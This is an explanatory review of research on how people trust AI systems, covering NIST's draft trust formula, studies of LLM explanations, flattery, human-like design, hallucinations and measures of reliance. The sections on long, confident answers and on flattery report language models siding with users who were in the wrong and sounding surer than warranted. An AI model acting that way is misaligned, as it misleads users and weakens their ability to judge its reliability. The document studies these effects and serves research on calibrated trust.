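Here u is the user, s the system and a the context in which she uses it. T is her trust in the system in that context. UTP, or user trust potential, covers her own attributes, such as personality, culture, age, technical competence and experience with other AI systems. PST, or perceived system trustworthiness, is how trustworthy the system seems to her in that context. The function f combines UTP and PST. Its true form is unknown, so for illustration Stanton and Jensen treat both as numbers between 0 and 1 and multiply them.

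PST has two parts of its own, which they also multiply for illustration. UX, or user experience, is mainly how efficient, effective and satisfying the system is to use. PTT, or perceived technical trustworthiness, is the user's verdict on nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. Each characteristic c contributes its pertinence p(c), meaning how much it matters in this context, times its sufficiency s(c), meaning how good its value is in view of the risk:

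PTT = the sum of p(c) × s(c) over all nine characteristics

p(c) = q(c) ÷ the sum of all nine q ratings

s(c) = m(c) ÷ r(a)

The user rates the importance of each of the nine characteristics from 1 to 10, and q(c) is the rating for characteristic c. Dividing each rating by the total of all nine gives weights that add up to 1. The characteristic's measured value is m(c), for example 90 per cent accuracy, and r(a) is the risk of the context, from 1 to 10.

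Stanton and Jensen compare a doctor using a diagnostic system in a critical care unit with a student using a music recommender on a college campus. The numbers are invented for illustration. The draft miscalculates some of the doctor's weights (it gives 9 ÷ 65 as about 0.12), so the table uses corrected values. The table also adds totals for all nine characteristics, calculated from the draft's ratings.

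| | Medical diagnosis | Music selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Importance of accuracy, q** | 9 out of a total of 65 | 9 out of a total of 44 |
| **Pertinence of accuracy, p** | 0.138 | 0.205 |
| **Measured accuracy, m** | 90% | 90% |
| **Risk, r** | 10 | 2 |
| **Sufficiency of accuracy, s** | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| **Contribution of accuracy, p × s** | 0.012 | 0.092 |
| **Total for all nine, PTT** | 0.074 | 0.288 |

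Both systems are right 90 per cent of the time, but accuracy adds about seven times as much to the student's verdict as to the doctor's. Most of the difference comes from risk, because a wrong song does very little harm. The music system also gets the higher total, even though it scores zero on objectivity, accountability and privacy. The first two matter little to the student, but he rates the importance of privacy at 5 out of 10.

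Because the formula divides by risk, the diagnostic system's total could not exceed 0.1 even if it scored 100 per cent on everything, so the doctor would barely trust a flawless machine. Stanton and Jensen warn against reading the result as a literal chance, but the problem is in the formula itself. Mayer and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping risk separate from trust, so the doctor could think highly of the system and still double-check it because a life is at stake.

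The formula also skips the step that Schlicker and colleagues describe. It uses each characteristic's measured value, which the user would usually have to guess from cues. More usefully, it treats user experience as a multiplier, so a more pleasant interface raises trust by the same proportion as a technical improvement of the same size. This fits the case of the nurse who trusted the sepsis tool because she liked its crisp screen.

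NIST accepted comments on the draft until 30 July 2021 and withdrew it on 4 January 2023 without giving a reason or naming a replacement. NIST's project page, *AI User Trust*, remains online for historical purposes and describes the work as a foundation for the agency's later research on measuring user trust. The draft did not quantify user trust potential or user experience, and it did not settle how to measure pertinence or rate risk, so nobody could have tested the full equation as written.

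### Long and confident answers

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce a fluent explanation of every answer, a cue that most earlier software lacked. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested what people learn from these explanations. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

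The researchers used three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and 301 participants. Two models answered multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school to professional level, and the third answered trivia questions. For each answer, the researchers recorded the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to the answer being right. Chatbot users don't normally see this number. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

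In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations as the models normally write them and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored about 0.59 to 0.60 on the AUC scale, where guessing would score 0.5, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore contained fairly good information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the people reading the explanations.

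Participants also thought the models were more accurate than they really were. With GPT-3.5, their estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. Someone used to a chatbot that handles most everyday questions well would overestimate it on such a set. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants could hardly tell good answers from bad ones.

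A second experiment, with 179 participants, varied the length of the models' explanations and whether they expressed low ("I am not sure"), medium ("I am somewhat sure") or high confidence ("I am sure"). There were three lengths. For GPT-3.5, a long explanation typically had 115 words and a short one 34, and the shortest version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. The longer the explanation, the more confident people were that the answer was right. Longer explanations did not make them better at spotting errors, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest ones.

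The wording also had a strong effect, and people responded to it sensibly. They believed "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate. In the terms of the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, ordinary explanations lacked the relevant cue, wording that matched the model's confidence, so people relied on an irrelevant one, length.

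Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why models sound surer than they are. Developers train models partly on people's preferences between answers, and people prefer long, detailed ones, so the training may reward seeming knowledgeable as well as being knowledgeable. Alternatively, once a model has produced an answer, it may go on to generate the text that best fits it, much as people talk themselves into a choice after making it. The first explanation is more worrying because it would mean that people's reliance on length and detail as signs of knowledge gives developers a reason, perhaps an unintended one, to produce those signs without the knowledge.

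All three models are several generations old. Current ones would get far more of these questions right, which should shrink the overestimate. But their remaining errors won't necessarily be easier to spot, and errors do more harm when people miss them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people given supporting material to help them check claims were still confident when they judged wrongly, averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

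### Flattery

People also seem to trust a chatbot more when it takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 language models did this. They used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, and included only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writers they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

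Two experiments then measured the effect on users. In one, 804 people read a dispute and an AI response that either supported or criticised the person asking. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's conduct as either justified or unjustified.

People who chatted with the flattering version rated it 8 per cent higher on performance trust (qualities such as being capable and dependable) and 9 per cent higher on moral trust (qualities such as being truthful and having integrity). They were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since published the work in *Science*, with a third experiment and 2,405 participants in all.

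The live experiment compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", rather than with a neutral one. The difference in trust might therefore come from criticism lowering trust rather than flattery raising it.

Two later studies that compared more than two kinds of response give this some support. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants used an objective, baseline, mildly flattering or strongly flattering version of an AI. On a five-point scale, they rated their trust in the baseline at 4.26 and in the objective version at 3.73. Trust in the baseline did not differ significantly from trust in either flattering version, so there was no clear gain from adding flattery to a chatbot's ordinary manner. However, the baseline may not be neutral, because the forum test by Cheng and colleagues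 suggests that chatbots' ordinary manner is already flattering.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that trust rose from critical responses to neutral or affirmative ones, then fell when responses became sycophantic or "hyper-sycophantic". Participants' ratings of how sycophantic the AI was jumped at the same point. Some comments in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) fit this pattern. Several participants said that agents lost credibility when they adjusted their views to match the user's, and ten complained that overly agreeable agents offered weak arguments. Another participant, though, thought it was fine for an AI to change its position if the user had made a good case.

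These findings are compatible if flattery works only when people take it for an honest opinion. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. An adviser's agreement is useful evidence only if the adviser would have disagreed had the user been wrong. A chatbot that agrees with everyone provides no such evidence, but a user cannot tell this from a single conversation. People are more likely to notice gross flattery, so moderate flattery is probably more dangerous.

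People may not be keen to find out, either. Everett and colleagues describe trust in AI as partly motivated. For example, people are less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they gain from it. Telling people about the flattery may not undo its effects. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it swayed them.

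### Human-like design

People treat computers as social beings to some extent, even when they know better. Stanton and Jensen describe experiments in which people were polite to computers, applied gender stereotypes to them and shared personal information in return for a computer's disclosures. The original participants were experienced users working with plain text, so these reactions don't require a face or a voice.

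People can misjudge a machine's abilities by judging them as they would a person's. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, a 2024 article on work by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan, gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar. One would expect her to be good at constructing sentences too, without asking. People make the same kind of inference about language models. It works for friends because human skills tend to go together in familiar ways, but a model's skills may not. A user who sees a chatbot solve a difficult problem may wrongly assume that it can handle an easier one.

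Cheng and colleagues also tested human-like style in the experiment with written responses. Some participants read responses in a friendly, intimate tone ("Hey there", "I'm here for you"), while others read the same content in a machine-like tone. The friendly tone didn't change people's views of the dispute, but it did affect moral trust, depending on the content. If the coefficients have their usual meaning, the friendly tone raised moral trust when the response was critical but not when it was flattering. Perhaps a warm tone and a supportive verdict both suggest goodwill, and people need only one of them. The effects were small, and the researchers reported none on performance trust.

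The evidence that human-like design makes people overestimate a system's accuracy is weaker than the evidence on length. Human-like design may have a greater effect after a system makes an error. Stanton and Jensen cite research in which people's trust held up better after errors when the automation was more human-like. This could help a reliable system recover from an early mistake, but it would also help an unreliable one keep people's trust despite its record. Everett and colleagues caution that the effect of human-likeness may differ between kinds of system, so results for chatbots may not apply to self-driving cars, for example.

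### What people learn from experience

Length, warmth and flattery might matter only at first, until users have seen enough results to judge a system by its record. Schlicker and colleagues think that regular users may learn which cues to rely on, or may get used to the system and stop paying attention. Early errors affect trust more than later ones and can leave people trusting a good system too little.

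In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested whether people can track a system's accuracy when they review every output and correct its mistakes. In their first experiment, 107 participants looked at 90 images in three rounds. A supposed AI system had drawn boxes around the human faces, and it was right for 80 per cent of the images in every round. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes. The researchers told about half of the participants that the system was learning from their feedback, although it never changed.

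After each round, participants estimated the system's accuracy. Their estimates fell between the first round and the third, regardless of the kind of feedback they gave or what they had been told. According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy in this kind of task, but the tests reported for this experiment provide weaker evidence. The difference in perceived accuracy between the two kinds of feedback was borderline, and the researchers did not count it as significant. They found no significant difference in trust. People who corrected the boxes did think the system had worsened more. An earlier study by the same team had found the stronger effect.

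In the next two experiments, a system sorted 45 textbook passages into history and computer science, again with 80 per cent accuracy throughout, and displayed the five words that had most influenced each decision. The first tested 144 online workers, and the second repeated it with 94 computing students and varied the order of the passages. This time, participants' estimates of the system's accuracy rose from the first round to the last in both experiments.

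Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to how subjective the tasks are. Whether a picture contains a face is a matter of fact, so people correcting boxes dwell on obvious mistakes. Which words best reveal a passage's topic is partly a matter of opinion, so people compare the system's reasoning with their own and may come to accept it. This could be part of the explanation, but estimates also rose among participants who gave the system no feedback. The displayed words may have mattered more, since they showed everyone reasons that often looked sensible. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the length of the task, so they cannot establish what caused the contrast.

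The participants had nearly ideal conditions for learning. They reviewed every output, and the researchers excluded anyone who correctly judged fewer than 75 per cent of either the system's errors or its correct results. The rest recognised most of the errors but still perceived a trend that wasn't there, downward in one task and upward in the other. To trust a system accurately, people therefore have to keep count as well as notice errors, and few keep count unless they have a reason to.

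### Errors that nobody discovers

Most users don't work in such conditions. People usually ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to notice a wrong one. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants could overrule the model, but they agreed with it 82 per cent of the time. In the cases where they changed its answer, theirs was right 33 per cent of the time and the model's 39 per cent.

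*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey of 192 people in German-speaking countries about their everyday experience with hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. Most of the questions were open. Of those who used language models, 68 per cent said they had come across hallucinations, 18 per cent said they hadn't, and 14 per cent weren't sure. Asked about the effect on their trust, 49 per cent reported no change, 20 per cent a slight loss and 31 per cent a significant loss.

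Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the situation rather than abandon it. Many participants described doing this, for example by checking facts for a university essay but not for a casual question. But the survey didn't measure how often the models were wrong, so it can't show whether anyone's trust was at the right level. Someone whose trust didn't change might have always expected errors or might have missed most of them.

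Some of the answers point to the second possibility. A few participants apparently learned about hallucinations from an example in the survey itself. One of them, who had been using AI for months, wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Other participants said that they always checked the model's output, then admitted to relying on its summaries without checking.

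Overall, 38 per cent said they always verified a model's output, 51 per cent said they sometimes did and 11 per cent said they never did. Users in general probably verify less often, since the researchers recruited through a university, email and LinkedIn. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 per cent of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

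Several participants checked answers selectively, when one seemed strange or their gut told them to. Someone who does this will catch the errors that look odd but miss the plausible ones, and each catch will strengthen her belief that she can spot errors. References can also mislead. In research that Ryser and colleagues cite, people trusted answers more when they included references, even fabricated ones, and lost trust only when they looked the references up and found them inaccurate.

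Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong and a user notices a quarter of the errors. She sees 5 mistakes in 100 answers and concludes that the chatbot is 95 per cent accurate, when the true figure is 80. Now suppose a new version gets 25 of every 100 answers wrong, but writes so fluently that she notices only 2 of the errors. She concludes that it has improved to 98 per cent, although its accuracy has fallen to 75. Using it more won't correct her estimate, because she will keep missing the same kind of mistake.

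Experience can correct a user's opinion of a system if she eventually learns which answers were right, including those that didn't look suspicious, and can connect the outcome to the system. A weather app meets these conditions every day. A chatbot that gives advice about a quarrel with a relative hardly ever does, because the user can't find out what would have happened if she had acted differently.

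The sepsis tool falls in between. When it raises an alert, the nurse goes to the patient and usually learns before long whether the alarm was real. When it raises no alert, she has no special reason to check. She might discover a missed case only when the patient becomes seriously ill, and not at all if he has moved to another ward by then. After a year she may have a very good idea of how many alerts are false and still trust the tool far too much when it raises none.

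## How to measure whether trust matches trustworthiness

To show that a nurse trusts the sepsis tool too much when it raises no alert, a researcher has to measure both her trust and the tool's performance, then compare them. The comparison is difficult because researchers usually report a tool's performance as a percentage of cases, but they report trust as a questionnaire score or a count of how often someone took advice.

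### What questionnaires measure

*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,156 studies from 2000 to 2023 that measured people's trust in AI. Everett and colleagues list twelve questionnaires for measuring it, with between 3 and 40 items each, and the items cover very different things. "The system performs the task accurately" measures perceived trustworthiness, which is a person's opinion of the system, while "I trust the system" comes closer to measuring trust itself. "I have already used similar systems" is about experience, and "The developers are trustworthy" is about a company. If a researcher adds such answers into one score, two people can get the same total for unrelated reasons.

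People who design these scales usually report their internal consistency, meaning how strongly the answers to different items go together. It is often high, reaching 0.97 out of 1 for one three-item scale. A high value is reassuring about the items, but it doesn't show whether the system deserves trust, because someone who is wrong about a tool can still give consistent answers.

Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, ask what a 5 on a seven-point scale means, and how the step from 4 to 5 compares with the step from 5 to 6. They also doubt that a score for a self-driving car means the same thing when a failure would cause a delay as when it would kill a passenger. Ratings can therefore show that one group trusts a tool more than another does, but not whether either group trusts it the right amount. If a tool catches 85 of every 100 cases, the scale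 gives no way to work out which rating would match that performance.

According to Benk and colleagues, to measure calibration researchers have to choose a contract, measure how well the system fulfills it, and measure how much people trust the system to fulfill it. In 2022, they knew of no structured way to do this except for simple contracts, such as a model's stated accuracy.

Asking users for percentages solves part of the problem. One of the twelve questionnaires asks what percentage of the time a robot will function successfully, and Steyvers and colleagues asked participants for the chance that each of a model's answers was right. If a user says 95 per cent and the true figure is 80, her estimate is 15 points too high. But the estimate is still only her opinion of the system and doesn't show whether she is willing to depend on it.

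### What behaviour measures

In the usual behavioural experiment, a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and may then change her own. Of the 22 studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed, 20 used this procedure. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out two simple measures based on it:

Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI's ÷ all decisions

Switch fraction = decisions the person switched to match the AI's ÷ decisions on which she first disagreed with it

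The agreement fraction tends to exaggerate reliance. If a doctor and an AI system both recognise an obvious fracture, they agree, but the doctor has not relied on the system. The switch fraction avoids this by counting only disagreements. Neither measure reflects whether the advice was good.

Behaviour also has causes other than trust. A person may switch to the AI's answer because she thinks highly of the AI or because her own answer was a guess. Some researchers instead use an economic game in which a person sends money to a partner, who decides how much to send back. Everett and colleagues argue that it is difficult to use an AI system as the partner, because it is unlikely to value money as a person does.

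### When people say one thing and do another

People's answers to trust questionnaires only partly match how often they follow an AI system's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Squaring that figure shows that the answers accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that people's overall propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI.

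*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of people following an AI that they distrust. Students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the right answer after each one. In the fifth conversation, 61 per cent of this group still gave up their own answer for the chatbot's. The group knew that the chatbot had often been wrong, and when asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7.

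The students had felt unsure about the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues calculated that around 40 per cent would have switched by chance, compared with the 61 per cent observed. The chatbot was also assigned the right answer in about half of the fifth conversations, so following it was not always a mistake. Still, the chatbot remained persuasive after four failures in a row.

In a second experiment, the students never learned the right answers. They rated the always-wrong chatbot as mistaken somewhat more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but the two chatbots persuaded them about equally often in the last conversation (89 per cent of the time for the always-wrong one and 90 per cent for the always-right one).

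Convenience can have a similar effect. In interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted AI less than they trusted human experts but used it more. One student knew that AI makes mistakes but liked being able to "check it privately without anyone judging me", and admitted using it more than was probably wise.

Conversely, Everett and colleagues cite several studies in which people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it, perhaps because new technology made them anxious or the risk seemed high. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example from 1994, in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. This brought people's confidence closer to the system's real reliability but hardly affected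 their willingness to take its advice.

A researcher who wants to know how much harm a bad system will do should therefore look at users' behaviour. Questionnaires are more useful for finding out why users behave as they do and whether a warning has at least changed their opinion.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Each of Lee and See's three properties needs a different measurement. One comparison between trust and capability is enough to check *calibration*. Measuring *resolution*, or how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, requires comparisons at two or more levels. Suppose a series of updates raises a system's accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent, while a user's estimate of it rises from 74 to 77. Her estimates are about right on average, but they rose by 3 points when accuracy rose by 30, so her trust has poor resolution. To measure *specificity*, or how far trust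 attaches to particular functions or moments, researchers have to ask about each ward, task or occasion separately, because people asked about "the system" tend to give one answer for all of them.

A user can follow an AI system as often as it is right and still fail completely to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and Ana and Ben each follow it in 80. Ana chooses her cases at random, while Ben follows it in exactly the cases where it is right.

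| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers followed (out of 80)** | 64 | 80 |
| **Wrong answers followed (out of 20)** | 16 | 0 |
| **Share of all answers followed** | 80% | 80% |
| **Share of right answers followed** | 80% | 100% |
| **Share of wrong answers followed** | 80% | 0% |

Ana and Ben both follow the system 80 per cent of the time, which is also how often it is right. But Ana is just as likely to follow a wrong answer as a right one, so only Ben discriminates between the two.

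If these are yes-or-no questions, Ana would have done better by following the AI every time. Rejecting its answer means giving the opposite one, so she gets 64 right by following the AI and 4 by rejecting it, or 68 in all. Always following it would have got her 80. Someone who correctly believes that a system is right 80 per cent of the time, but cannot tell when, should always follow it rather than follow it 80 per cent of the time. Matching the rate of reliance to the rate of accuracy is therefore a poor target, even though it sounds like calibration.

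Overall scores can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people showed no sign of having become better at telling right advice from wrong. When an AI is right more often than not, people can raise such a score by following its advice more often.

### Relying on right advice and rejecting wrong advice

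The most common way to assess reliance is to count two errors. A person over-relies when she accepts wrong advice and under-relies when she rejects right advice. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) objected that this mixes up the effect of the advice with what the person would have done anyway. If her first answer is wrong, the AI gives the same answer and she keeps it, the usual method records over-reliance, even though the advice didn't change her answer.

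They proposed counting only the cases in which one of the two was right at the start and the other wrong. Their two measures, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces, are relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = cases where she was wrong, the AI was right, and she switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where she was wrong and the AI was right

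RSR = cases where she was right, the AI was wrong, and she kept the right answer ÷ all cases where she was right and the AI was wrong

Ben would score 1 on both. For a less perfect example, suppose two doctors, Carla and Dan, each read 100 scans and decide whether there is a tumour. On their own, each is right on 70 scans, and the AI is right on 80. The doctor and the AI are both right on 60 scans and both wrong on 10. That leaves 20 where only the AI is right and 10 where only the doctor is. Dan always adopts the AI's answer, while Carla adopts it in 20 of the 30 disagreements.

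| | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| **Switches to the AI when only it is right (out of 20)** | 15 | 20 |
| **Stands firm when only the doctor is right (out of 10)** | 5 | 0 |
| **RAIR** | 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 | 20 ÷ 20 = 1 |
| **RSR** | 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 | 0 ÷ 10 = 0 |
| **Final answers right (out of 100)** | 60 + 15 + 5 = 80 | 60 + 20 + 0 = 80 |

RAIR and RSR together can distinguish the two doctors, but final accuracy can't. A researcher who reported only RAIR would conclude that Dan relies on the AI perfectly. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR.

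The pair needs a separate standard for what counts as good enough. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if it makes the person and the AI together more accurate than either would be alone. Both doctors fail that standard because the AI alone would have got 80 right.

Researchers have not agreed on these measures, so a finding of over-reliance in one study may not count as over-reliance in another. Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, ten used the older one, and two used a third from Cabitza and colleagues, which also measures whether the AI's influence left the person better or worse off.

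### Following too much, or following in the wrong cases

Carla and Dan lose accuracy for different reasons, and Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) offer a way to separate them in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They start from the premise that people can only judge how likely advice is to be right, given what they see. Someone who follows a source that is right nine times in ten will sometimes accept a wrong answer, but that doesn't make her decision a mistake. Counting every accepted error as over-reliance means judging her decision by information she didn't have when she made it.

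Guo and colleagues define a person's *reliance level* as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They then compare four scores:

- R₀, the *rational baseline*, is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI and never following it.
- R, the *rational benchmark*, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information as the person and always picks whichever answer is more likely to pay off.
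- Rᵐ is the best score that the ideal decision-maker could get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did.
- B is the person's actual score.

The difference R − R₀, written Δ, is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case between the two answers. The two losses are fractions of it:

Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ

Reliance loss is the drop in performance from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss is the drop from following it in the wrong cases.

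Suppose the two doctors' 30 disagreements with the AI fall into two kinds that the doctors can tell apart. In 20, the scan has poor contrast, and the AI is right 18 times. In the other 10, the patient has a metal implant, which makes the AI unreliable, so it is right only twice. An ideal doctor would follow the AI when the contrast is poor and her own judgment when there is an implant. She would get 18 + 8 = 26 of the disagreements right. Adding the 60 cases where the doctor and the AI were both right at the start gives 86. The baseline is 80, so Δ is 6.

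| | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliance level** | 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67 | 30 ÷ 30 = 1 |
| **Actual score, B** | 80 | 80 |
| **Best score at that reliance level, Rᵐ** | 86 | 80 |
| **Reliance loss** | (86 − 86) ÷ 6 = 0 | (86 − 80) ÷ 6 = 1 |
| **Discrimination loss** | (86 − 80) ÷ 6 = 1 | (80 − 80) ÷ 6 = 0 |

Carla follows the AI as often as she should, but in the wrong cases. Telling her to trust it more or less wouldn't help. She needs to learn about implants instead. Dan follows it too often. His discrimination loss is zero because he accepts everything and so has no cases to choose between, which doesn't show that he can tell good advice from bad.

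On Schemmer and colleagues' measures, the ideal doctor has a RAIR of 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9 and an RSR of 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8, although nobody with the same information could do better. The two ratios are easy to compute and useful for comparing people, but a score below 1 doesn't prove that someone relied on the AI badly.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments and reached some different conclusions from the original researchers. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI of about their own ability. Explanations did not improve their results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but nearly all of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan,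 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by consulting them as well, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI together doing better than the AI alone.

To use this method, researchers need each person's own answer as well as the AI's, and they have to estimate what an ideal decision-maker could have known. That estimate is difficult when every case is unique, as with written reviews. Treating the collected data as if it covered every possible case makes the ideal score too high, while grouping similar cases makes it too low, so Guo and colleagues suggest calculating both as upper and lower bounds. Both losses are also divided by Δ, so they become very large and unstable when Δ is close to zero.

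### Testing whether trust is warranted

None of these measures reveals what a person's trust rests on. Jacovi and colleagues turn their definition of warranted trust into a practical test with three steps:

1. Measure people's trust in the system.
2. Change how good the system really is, for example by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more their trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

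The experiments by Jones and colleagues are a version of this test that compares different groups of people instead of measuring before and after. In the final task of their third experiment, the chatbot had to talk students out of a correct answer that they were, on average, 95 per cent sure of. Among students who had been told the right answers along the way, it succeeded 67 per cent of the time if it had been right in the earlier conversations and 21 per cent if it had been wrong. Among those who had not been told, it succeeded 38 per cent of the time if it had been right and 48 per cent if it had been wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. The students' reliance was therefore sensitive to the chatbot's accuracy only when they had been told the answers.

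Even without that feedback, participants could sometimes tell a good argument from a bad one. In the first conversation of the second experiment, which was always about a question they felt sure of, the chatbot persuaded 88 per cent of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 54 per cent when it was wrong. But there was no sign that they used the quality of its arguments to judge the chatbot the next time.

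The test needs a control group whose system stays the same. In a study by Honeycutt and colleagues, participants believed that a system was getting better or worse when its accuracy never changed. A researcher who only compared trust before and after would have mistaken that drift for a response to a real change. The size of the change also matters, because people may notice when a tool fails completely but miss a drop from 85 to 60 correct cases in 100. The versions should differ only in accuracy. If the less accurate one also writes clumsily, people may be reacting to its prose.

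A large response can be excessive. If someone abandons a tool after a small decline, their distrust is warranted by this test but too strong. The test therefore works best alongside a measure of calibration.

### Stakes in the laboratory

Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust requires risk, so an experiment in which nothing can go wrong for the participants does not measure it. Participants in many experiments risk little. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 recruited novices such as online crowd workers, almost half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. The review also cites evidence that people over-rely on AI less when a right answer matters a lot to them, as when they want to avoid sending an unprofessional email to their boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet.

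For this reason, the finding that students followed a chatbot they had rated 2.5 out of 7 is strong evidence about persuasion but weaker evidence about trust. A wrong answer in a physics quiz has almost no consequences for a student, while the rating was about a real situation, where bad advice could do harm. Some of the students may have been consistent, letting the chatbot decide when little was at stake and intending to ignore it when more was.

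Researchers can add modest risk to an experiment by paying participants for correct answers, but they can't ethically endanger a patient to see how a nurse responds to AI advice. The best evidence about trust under serious risk will probably come from observing people at work. Low-stakes experiments are still useful for studying whether people can tell right advice from wrong, since that is a skill that can be tested without risk.

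### Decisions without a known right answer

All the measures so far assume that someone knows the right answer. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that researchers have applied the idea of calibrated trust in areas where no one does. In the paper's example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was well placed, but that does little to show whether she decided well. She might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

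They borrow a distinction from decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, the options and possible outcomes are known, and the probabilities are either known or could be found out. In a *large-world* problem, some of the options, outcomes or goals are unknown and may be unknowable. Calibration belongs to small worlds, in their view, for three reasons:

- It needs someone who can say whether the AI's output was correct, and for many real decisions nobody can.
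- It needs a stable standard, but people often work out what they want while deciding, and an AI can change what they want.
- It treats the decision as fixed, so that the only thing left to settle is whether to accept the advice. Much of the difficulty usually lies earlier, in working out the goals and finding the options.

Experiments by Cheng and colleagues give some evidence for the second reason. In them, a flattering chatbot left people more convinced that they were in the right. Someone who later judges the chatbot's advice will probably think it was good, because the chatbot has changed the standard she judges it by.

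Benk and Sokol anticipate the reply that calibration only needs better mathematics, and they use the framework of Guo and colleagues as their example. It assumes known payoffs, an ideal decision-maker who updates her beliefs perfectly, and a best possible score. They say it works only because the decision problem is already settled. In a 2025 paper, Hullman, Kale and Hartline, two of whom worked on that framework, argue that many experiments leave their decision problems underspecified, and that studies without such a framework should count mainly as descriptive. Benk and Sokol welcome the first claim as support but reject the second because it ties the field to one idea of decision-making and excludes the settings that interest them most.

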